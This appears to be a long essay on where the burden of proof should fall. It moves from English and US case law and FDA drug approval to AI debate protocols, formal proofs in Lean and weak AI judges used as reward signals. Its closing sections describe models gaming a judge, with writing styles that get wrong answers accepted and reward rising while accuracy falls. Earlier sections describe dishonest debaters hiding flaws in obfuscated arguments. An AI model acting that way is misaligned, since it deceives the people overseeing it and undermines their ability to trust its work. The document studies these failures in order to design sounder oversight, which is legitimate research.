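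The strength of the inference from a party's silence depends on how likely that party is to have the evidence. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who hears two parties but cannot verify how much either knows. Unravelling then fails, because a silent party may have nothing to disclose, but the arbitrator can still use a simple rule based on how well informed each side probably is. Silence should count more against a company that keeps detailed records than against a customer who was not there.

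Silence is also weaker evidence when proof is expensive to produce. If producing the stone costs the goldsmith £2, he will stay silent when it is worth £7 or more. Producing a £7 stone would cost him £9 in total, while silence would cost him £8.50, the average value of the stones he would withhold. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat missing evidence as a special case of expensive evidence, in which the cost of producing it is in effect infinite. They also find that everyone will pay to disclose if the worst possibilities are bad enough, because silence then looks too damaging.

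Forgery is a different problem because it makes the evidence itself less informative. If the goldsmith can hand over a piece of glass and the jury cannot tell, an honest goldsmith whose stone really was cheap has no way to prove it. A burden of production separates honest parties from dishonest ones only if the evidence is much harder for dishonest parties to produce. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) studies lawsuits in which the parties may distort the evidence. The usual civil standard, together with rules excluding some kinds of evidence, can still give people good reasons to take care, but the same rules can also produce a bad result. Telling courts which side has the burden then helps by coordinating what everyone expects.

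Honest parties who cannot prove their case will lose, so Hay adds the social cost of wrong decisions to the cost of evidence when considering where the burden should fall. Suppose the warehouse has lost its records in 10% of the cases in which it is right, and each wrong verdict does harm worth 200. The average cost of giving it the burden rises from 4.5 to 90% × (90% × 5 + 10% × 200), or about 22. If the customer can always find an expert for 100, the average cost of giving her the burden is 10, so she should now have it.

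### What only the accused knows

English criminal law sometimes makes the accused prove something because nobody else is likely to know it. Steven Lambert had a bag with cocaine in it and said that he neither knew nor suspected what it contained. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, he had to prove his ignorance. The trial judge told the jury that this was a burden of persuasion. The jury convicted Lambert, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison.

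Such a rule changes the standard of proof as well as the side that must meet it. If the jury thinks it 60% likely that Lambert knew about the drugs, he has failed to prove his ignorance on the balance of probabilities, and they must convict. On this issue, the threshold for conviction falls from the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies to 50%.

In *R v. Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords decided that courts could read the Act as placing only an "evidential burden" on the accused, the English term for a burden of production. He has to raise a real question about what he knew, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew or had reason to suspect. The Law Gazette reported that the Lords thought this reading made the Act compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling did not help Lambert, because the majority also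 held that the Human Rights Act, which required the new reading, did not apply to events before it came into force. For that reason, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* treats the ruling on the burden as *obiter*, a comment not necessary to the decision.

Dividing the burdens this way seems right for cases like Lambert's. He is the best source on what he believed, so it makes sense for him to speak first. But he may have little evidence to offer except his word, and a guilty man can say the same thing just as easily.

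Three years later, in *Sheldrake v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), the Lords allowed a full burden of persuasion on the accused. Sheldrake was in charge of a car with too much alcohol in his breath. He had a defence if he could prove he was not likely to drive. According to Oxford University Press, the Lords reasoned that the rule was meant to prevent death and injury from unfit drivers, and that whether Sheldrake was likely to drive depended so much on his own knowledge that it was more appropriate for him to prove he was not.

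*Reverse Burden and Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2005) discusses Sheldrake's case and a terrorism case that the Lords heard with it. In the terrorism case, a man accused of belonging to a banned organisation had a defence if he joined before the ban and had taken no part in its activities since. The Lords, by three to two, gave him only an evidential burden. Lord Bingham pointed out that terrorist organisations do not keep minutes or records that would help a former member. Both men knew the truth about themselves, but a driver who had been drinking might at least call as a witness the friend who was coming to collect him. A mistake could also do much more harm in the terrorism case, because the maximum sentence was ten years for membership and three months for Sheldrake's offence.

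### Speakers who stay well clear of the line

In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a burden of proof on the people who knew the facts best. California gave veterans a property tax exemption, but not if they advocated overthrowing the government by force. Applicants had to sign a declaration that they did not, and if the tax assessor was not satisfied, they had to persuade him. Lawrence Speiser refused to sign and lost the exemption.

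The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the state could deny the exemption to people who actually advocated violent overthrow. It also accepted that making taxpayers prove their claims is usually fair. But the line between lawful and unlawful advocacy is hard to draw, and officials will sometimes put a lawful speaker on the wrong side of it. Justice Brennan reasoned that someone who has to prove his speech is lawful "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than if the state had the burden.

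A calculation limited to the cost of evidence and the errors in decided cases would leave out this harm, because a veteran who avoids political argument never has a dispute with the assessor. Kaplow includes this kind of chilling in his model. The problem is worse for speech than for most activities, since the speaker bears the whole risk while other people share the benefit. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court applied the same reasoning to film censorship and held that a censor who wants to ban a film must prove that the law does not protect it.

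### The drug company's burden

American law puts the burden on the applicant for medicines, and some people want to do the same for AI developers. Since 1938, companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe. At first they could start selling it after a fixed period, normally 60 days, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962, Congress required them to show that the drug was also effective, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, and to wait for the FDA's approval. Since then, a drug has stayed off the market while the FDA is undecided.

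The cost formula seems to favour this arrangement. The company has the drug and the early test results, while patients and doctors would find it very hard to test a new drug themselves. Only about one in ten drugs that companies start testing in people reach the market, so the claim that a new drug is safe and effective is usually wrong. But Hay and Spier assume that the parties already know what the evidence shows, so only a party in the right pays to present it. A drug company has to pay for trials to find out, including the ones that fail. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that companies spend a median of about $1 billion to develop each new drug, including the cost of failures and of capital.

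In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. He found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. New drugs also became rarer in countries that had not changed their rules, so the law did not cause all of the decline. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the stricter rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug.

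Supporters of the law often cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had repeatedly told the company that its evidence of safety was inadequate. This is good evidence for making companies prove safety, but the 1938 law Kelsey was using already required that. The case offers little evidence on whether companies should also have to prove effectiveness, a requirement Congress added after the disaster.

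A better test of that requirement comes from the drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market before 1962 on evidence of safety alone. The agency had expert panels review them, and by 1984 it had reached a decision on most of the 3,443 products, finding 2,225 effective and 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective. Peltzman thought that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, which could still be true if the ineffective products sold poorly. But a patient who takes a useless drug may also miss a treatment that works, and the count of products does not measure that harm.

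Some of the delay comes from slow review, which the FDA can speed up without moving the burden of proof. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that allow the agency to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that people had lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even the lower estimate of the benefit is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm.

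The standard of evidence could also vary with the disease. The FDA conventionally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work in a trial. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the figure that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, they got between 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer they got between 1.2% and 1.5%. On their figures, the usual rule is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

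A burden on the applicant works badly when nobody stands to gain enough from meeting it. Once a drug's patent has expired, a company that pays for a trial of a new use has to share the benefit with every competitor that makes the drug. The treatment might be worth far more to patients than the trial would cost, but no company has a good reason to run the trial. In that case, the lack of evidence is almost no indication of whether the drug works, and a publicly funded trial may be the only way to find out.

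The FDA has also tried letting companies meet part of the burden after approval. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs for serious conditions on preliminary evidence, provided the company completes another trial. It approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on these terms in 2011. The follow-up trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023 while the company contested its withdrawal. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry, because it no longer loses sales while the evidence is uncertain.

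## Should an AI that asserts an answer have to prove it?

A drug stays off the market until its maker proves it works. People could treat an AI model's answer the same way and accept it only if the model proves it, or they could accept it unless somebody finds a mistake. The choice matters most when people can't check the answer themselves, for example because the model has written a hundred thousand lines of code.

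Computer scientists call a checking procedure sound if it rejects false claims and complete if it accepts true ones. If the model is in the position of a prosecutor, a failure of soundness corresponds to convicting an innocent person, and a failure of completeness corresponds to acquitting a guilty one.

| | The judge accepts the claim | The judge rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct | Failure of completeness, like a false acquittal |
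| The claim is false | Failure of soundness, like a false conviction | Correct |

A judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound, just as a court that never convicts anyone never convicts an innocent person. It is harder to stay sound while accepting a useful share of true claims.

### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018). One model, the proposer, gives an answer. A second model, the critic, attacks it. A human decides which model wins, and training rewards the winner. The paper gives the example of choosing a holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human might never have thought of the passport, but can judge a dispute about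 it.

Adding up a long list of numbers shows why this could work for very long arguments. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time, and the proposer states a total for a list of 1,024 numbers. The proposer splits the list in half and states the total of each half. The human checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If they do but the claimed total is wrong, the total of at least one half must also be wrong, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half, and after ten rounds only one number is left for the human to look up, so the human has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

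The proposer has to break its claim into parts, and the critic has to find the false one. This works for addition because the critic can redo the sum, and the human never checks the totals that the critic doesn't dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that the method can settle enormously long calculations, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. OpenAI also acknowledged that humans might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, because they may believe what they want to believe.

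### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people played all three roles in debates about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument so long that the opponent could not find its fatal error. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. This is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

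Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without learning something about where the factors are, which is extremely hard. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits each range again, and almost every range the judge looks at will contain no factor.

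The honest debater's argument is a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the proof's steps must be wrong, without saying which. The judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere, whether or not the flaw exists.

Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could detect this particular trick, because a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If the critic can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor proves much less.

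The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two of them and had reached about 30 steps with less than half of each argument complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 96% sure of each, the judge should be only 29% sure of the conclusion, even when every step is true. A plaintiff who has to prove several elements faces the same difficulty.

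A judge who accepts every argument the critic doesn't refute will accept false answers with well-hidden flaws. Rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw would keep those answers out, but it would also reject true answers that only a long and delicate argument can support. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it.

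Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments of either kind.

One response is to make the proposer do more work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a scheme in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the proposer has to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

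### Doubt without a location

A reviewer who is handed one enormous, tangled function can reasonably say that it probably contains bugs, without being able to point to one. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, use this example to explain a form of debate in which the critic has only to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

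1. The proposer gives an answer, and the critic states how likely it is to be correct.
2. The proposer breaks the answer into subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The proposer says whether the critic's estimate for the original claim was too high, too low or about right. It gains points if the estimate conflicts with the new probabilities in the direction it named, and loses points if the conflict goes the other way.
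5. The proposer chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with that subclaim as the claim in dispute.
6. At the end, a human decides whether the last subclaim is true. The proposer gains or loses according to how far the critic's probability was from the truth, and in which direction.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. Suppose the proposer's answer is false and depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. In the older kind of debate, the critic would have to guess and would be right one time in ten. Here it can call the answer false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the proposer picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its expected gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. Arguing that 90% is too high does no better, so the proposer gains nothing from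 a flaw that neither side can find.

The proposer now has the burden of persuasion, and a critic with a reasonable doubt doesn't have to prove where the mistake is. But the critic can't safely doubt everything, because the proposer gains points whenever the critic gives too low a rating to a subclaim the proposer knows is true.

### When small doubts are enough

An honest proposer can lose if small doubts about the parts are enough to defeat the whole argument. Suppose an answer is true and depends on 100 necessary steps. A dishonest critic can say that exactly one step is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. The critic is completely wrong about the answer but only one percentage point wrong about each step, so the proposer gains very little by exposing the error.

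Now suppose the proposer claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and cites 66 of 99 studies in support. To deny the claim, the critic has to suppose that at least 17 of the 66 are unsound, which leaves at most 49 in favour. Even if the critic spreads its doubt evenly across the 66, it has to give each study about a 26% chance of being unsound. A proposer that knows the studies are sound can gain far more from an error that large than from a smaller one.

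In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part of an argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | False parts needed to overturn it | Share of the supporting parts | ρ |
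|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 of 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 of 66 | 26% | about 4 |

The people running the debate choose the highest ρ they will accept. An honest proposer can win if it has an argument at least that stable and knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up. It loses if all its arguments are less stable. Estimates of 99% for each step fit a true argument with 100 sound steps almost as well as a false one with a single hidden flaw, so the debate provides no way to distinguish them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject both, which they describe as erring on the side of safety.

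Rejecting an answer does not establish the opposite, just as an acquittal does not prove innocence. A yes-or-no question may have no stable argument for either answer, in which case the debate produces no answer.

The proof of soundness does not need stability, but it has other limits. It covers a critic with about as much computing power as the proposer, and it applies on average over many questions, so a particular false answer could still get through. The computing power allowed to the critic also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims at a time, that factor is about a billion. For the 99 studies, the guarantee would be useless in practice.

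The main theorem also had to be corrected, because the first version, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Is it only a problem of completeness?

Dishonest proposers gain nothing from obfuscation in this kind of debate, so the problem arguably now affects only completeness. The researcher Jacob Pfau raised this point with Barnes in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes had praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau asked why, and suggested that even if she already knew obfuscation threatened only completeness, most other people who had worried about it probably did not, so the result should be significant for them.

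Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The 2020 work was about how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she had never denied that a judge could stay sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the original physics examples.

Barnes and Irving agree on what kind of problem it is, but Barnes seems right that this doesn't make it smaller. A judge who ignored every long argument would also be sound. The new protocol improves on that judge by accepting stable arguments, so its value depends on how many of the answers people need have stable arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes that the theory leaves this open, and he wants more experiments with human debaters and more datasets designed to expose obfuscation.

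Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But a human judge may find it hard to tell whether the pieces are independent. Poisson's calculations about French juries had the same weakness.

The soundness result also assumes that the critic knows roughly what the proposer knows. A commenter asked what happens if only the proposer knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if the proposer is much stronger. A company that trained its critic less well than its proposer would therefore lose some of the protection, even if it followed all the debate's rules.

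### Picking a part at random

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), the critic doesn't have to estimate anything. The proposer states whether each subclaim is true or false, and the critic checks whether the conclusion depends too much on a few of them. If it does, the proposer loses immediately. If not, the critic picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until a human judges the last subclaim.

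They measure this dependence by fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to equal ρ. To calculate it, the critic gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ. For the 66 supporting studies, it takes at least 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each study can have a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If all 100 steps are necessary, a single error can overturn the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and the total is 100.

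The weights also set how often the critic picks each subclaim. If the proposer's claim about the studies is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be unsound, so a random pick finds one of them at least a quarter of the time. The proposer then has to defend that false subclaim by breaking it into parts, and the critic again has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4, the chance that one debate catches a false answer is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64.

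A single debate has only a one in 64 chance of catching a false answer, but the judge can repeat the debate with new random picks. After about 293 debates, the chance is 99%. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000. When every part is necessary, ρ is as large as the number of parts, so the saving disappears.

This protocol has two further advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each model's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the critic's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on how the proposer plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

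They also prove that no other set of rules can do much better. If even the best way of breaking down an answer has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, any procedure that can only put questions to a human needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgments to be 99% reliable. With three levels, that is 63 judgments when ρ is 4 and 980,000 when ρ is 100. Within this framework, a sound procedure therefore has to reject true but delicate answers unless people are willing to check nearly everything.

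The calculation treats the human's final judgments as correct. Suppose the human wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, independently each time. An honest proposer would then lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but an honest proposer would lose about three debates on average and a dishonest one might lose only about five. Somebody would have to set a standard of proof by deciding how many losses to allow, and so how many false answers to accept in order to avoid rejecting true ones. That standard would have to reflect how bad each error is.

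### Rules of evidence for debaters

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has compared AI debate with the law of evidence, because trials are one of the few kinds of debate that have high stakes and are supposed to find the truth. American courts generally admit any relevant evidence, and most of the law of evidence consists of exceptions to that rule. Many of these exist because fact-finders make predictable mistakes. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters not to use kinds of argument that have proved misleading, or having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them.

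This could work for arguments that are easy to recognise, such as an appeal to sympathy. It is less promising for obfuscated arguments, because Barnes and Christiano found no feature that separated them from honest ones. A mediator who had to decide whether an argument contained a hidden flaw would face the same problem as the judge.

The sensitivity test in Li and colleagues' protocol avoids this difficulty. It works like a rule of admissibility in that it excludes an argument before anyone decides whether its parts are true. The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts. Like many rules of evidence, the test also excludes some correct arguments.

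O'Keefe acknowledges that some legal rules have purposes other than accuracy. Attorney-client privilege, for example, keeps good evidence from the jury to protect the relationship between clients and their lawyers. He gives the reasonable-doubt standard as another example. Copying the rules of evidence would therefore not settle which errors an AI's judge should prefer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

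Most mathematical proofs are as sensitive as an argument can be, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Barnes used them as an example of arguments that the stability requirement rules out. But if a computer can check every step, nobody needs to pick steps at random to check, so the sensitivity does no harm.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use the program Lean to do this. Requiring a formal proof is the most extreme form of the burden of production. If an AI cannot produce one, its answer is not considered, and if it can, the judge does not have to weigh whether the formal statement follows.

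Until recently, meeting this burden took too much work for most results. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Hay and Spier compared evidence costs in lawsuits, and by their reasoning, such a large drop in the work needed for a proof strengthens the case for making the side with the claim prove it.

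OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows what such a rule would admit and exclude. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones had none.

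The papers with code are probably more reliable, because Lean would normally reject a formal proof that contained a sign error. The three withdrawals are only weak evidence of that reliability. All three resulted from a single mistake, and since 55% of the papers had no code, a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among those.

A judge who accepted only papers with code would have kept out the three withdrawn papers and about 394 others. Some of the others may contain undiscovered mistakes, but many are presumably correct. The loss is smaller than in a criminal trial because the judge doesn't have to reach a final verdict. A paper without code can wait until a person or an AI formalises it.

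A formal proof can also prove the wrong statement. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

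The code may also cover less than the paper. Xena found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

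Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the paper's claim. This is usually easy for an expert, but not always. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. The mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the sporadic group definitions are right. People must also be able to run the check. He could not compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on his own computer, and declined to comment on that proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof.

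Even a correct formal proof of the right statement does not show that the written argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial and a wrong proof of it, which factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the chatbot to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

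Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results can't assume that the code verifies them. An AI that submits a formal proof has met its burden for the theorem in the code, but it still has to prove anything else that the paper claims.

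## What happens when a weak AI judge must accept or reject an answer?

A program like Lean can't check most of what people ask AI models to do, so somebody has to read the answer and decide whether to accept it. Developers sometimes give that job to another AI model, and during training its verdict becomes the reward. The judge may well be weaker than the model it judges, because the model available to oversee a new one is often older or smaller. It can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance, or failure of soundness) or reject a right one (a false rejection, or failure of completeness).

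### Adding a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic makes a weak judge more accurate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one condition, a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct without help from a critic. In the other, the stronger model also played a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the answer and explained why.

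The experiment used five pairs of models. The table shows how the judge's score changed when a critic took part. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
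|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the top three pairs. The changes in the bottom two are small enough to be chance. The first result also depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, since a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

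Where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false rejection rate stayed roughly flat. If 400 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge would accept 29 to 40 fewer of them. In signal detection terms, the critic improved the evidence and left the cutoff roughly unchanged.

The Opus pair fits this description least well. Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many right answers when judging alone, and the largest change with a critic was that it accepted more of them. A critic may therefore correct whichever mistake a particular judge tends to make, and two of the three judges happened to accept too many wrong answers.

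### Why two pairs gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues found that a useful critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could help its judge much. All five debaters were better at checking an answer than at producing one, as models usually are, so that comparison did not explain why some pairs did better than others.

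Those two judges also did less of their own checking after a critic gave its opinion. They mostly summarised the opinion, while the other three treated it as a claim to verify. For the gpt-oss judge, the share of reviewed verdicts that involved independent checking fell from 82% to 31%. Even a fairly good second opinion can leave accuracy unchanged if it replaces the judge's own work.

Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, or whether either alone would cancel the benefit. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairs is a small number to draw a rule from. They recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge before using debate. That is sensible, but it requires problems with known answers, and people most need a judge when they don't have any.

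Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the whole exchange or only the opening statements. One independent critique seems to be enough for labelling answers.

### Is it worse to accept a wrong answer?

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more important error when verdicts serve as rewards. They argue that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. This is a claim about the relative harm of the two errors, much like Blackstone's. They did not train any models to test it.

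Taken literally, the argument is weak. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. What pushes the model towards right answers is the difference between what they earn on average and what wrong answers earn:

(1 − false rejection rate) − false acceptance rate.

Raising either error rate by one percentage point shrinks this difference by the same amount, as in Ivan Png's result about deterrence. Rejecting a right answer also does harm, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, then make those with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely. The rejected right answer becomes less likely, just as a wrong answer would.

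The judge's mistakes may not be random, because a model in training can learn to exploit them. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, honest attempts earn 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 on average. If the model then finds a style of writing that gets any answer accepted 95% of the time, that style earns 0.95, so training will favour it whether or not the answers are right. Eliminating every false rejection would raise the honest reward only to 0.64. A stricter judge that wasn't fooled by the style would keep the reward for honest attempts higher even if it also rejected 20% of right answers, because honest attempts would still earn 0.52 and the style would earn very little.

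So I think the conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Rewarding a model based on the judge's verdicts teaches it to give wrong answers that the judge accepts and to avoid right answers that the judge rejects. A predictable false acceptance is therefore much more dangerous than a random one. But a judge can also be too strict. If it rejects 95% of right answers and every wrong one, it accepts right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which leaves the model little to learn from.

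### Training against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the missing training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

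Without a critic, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution. With a critic, the same model also learned to attack solutions, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

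| How the model trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic produced a modest gain of 2.1 points, which closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with the correct answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

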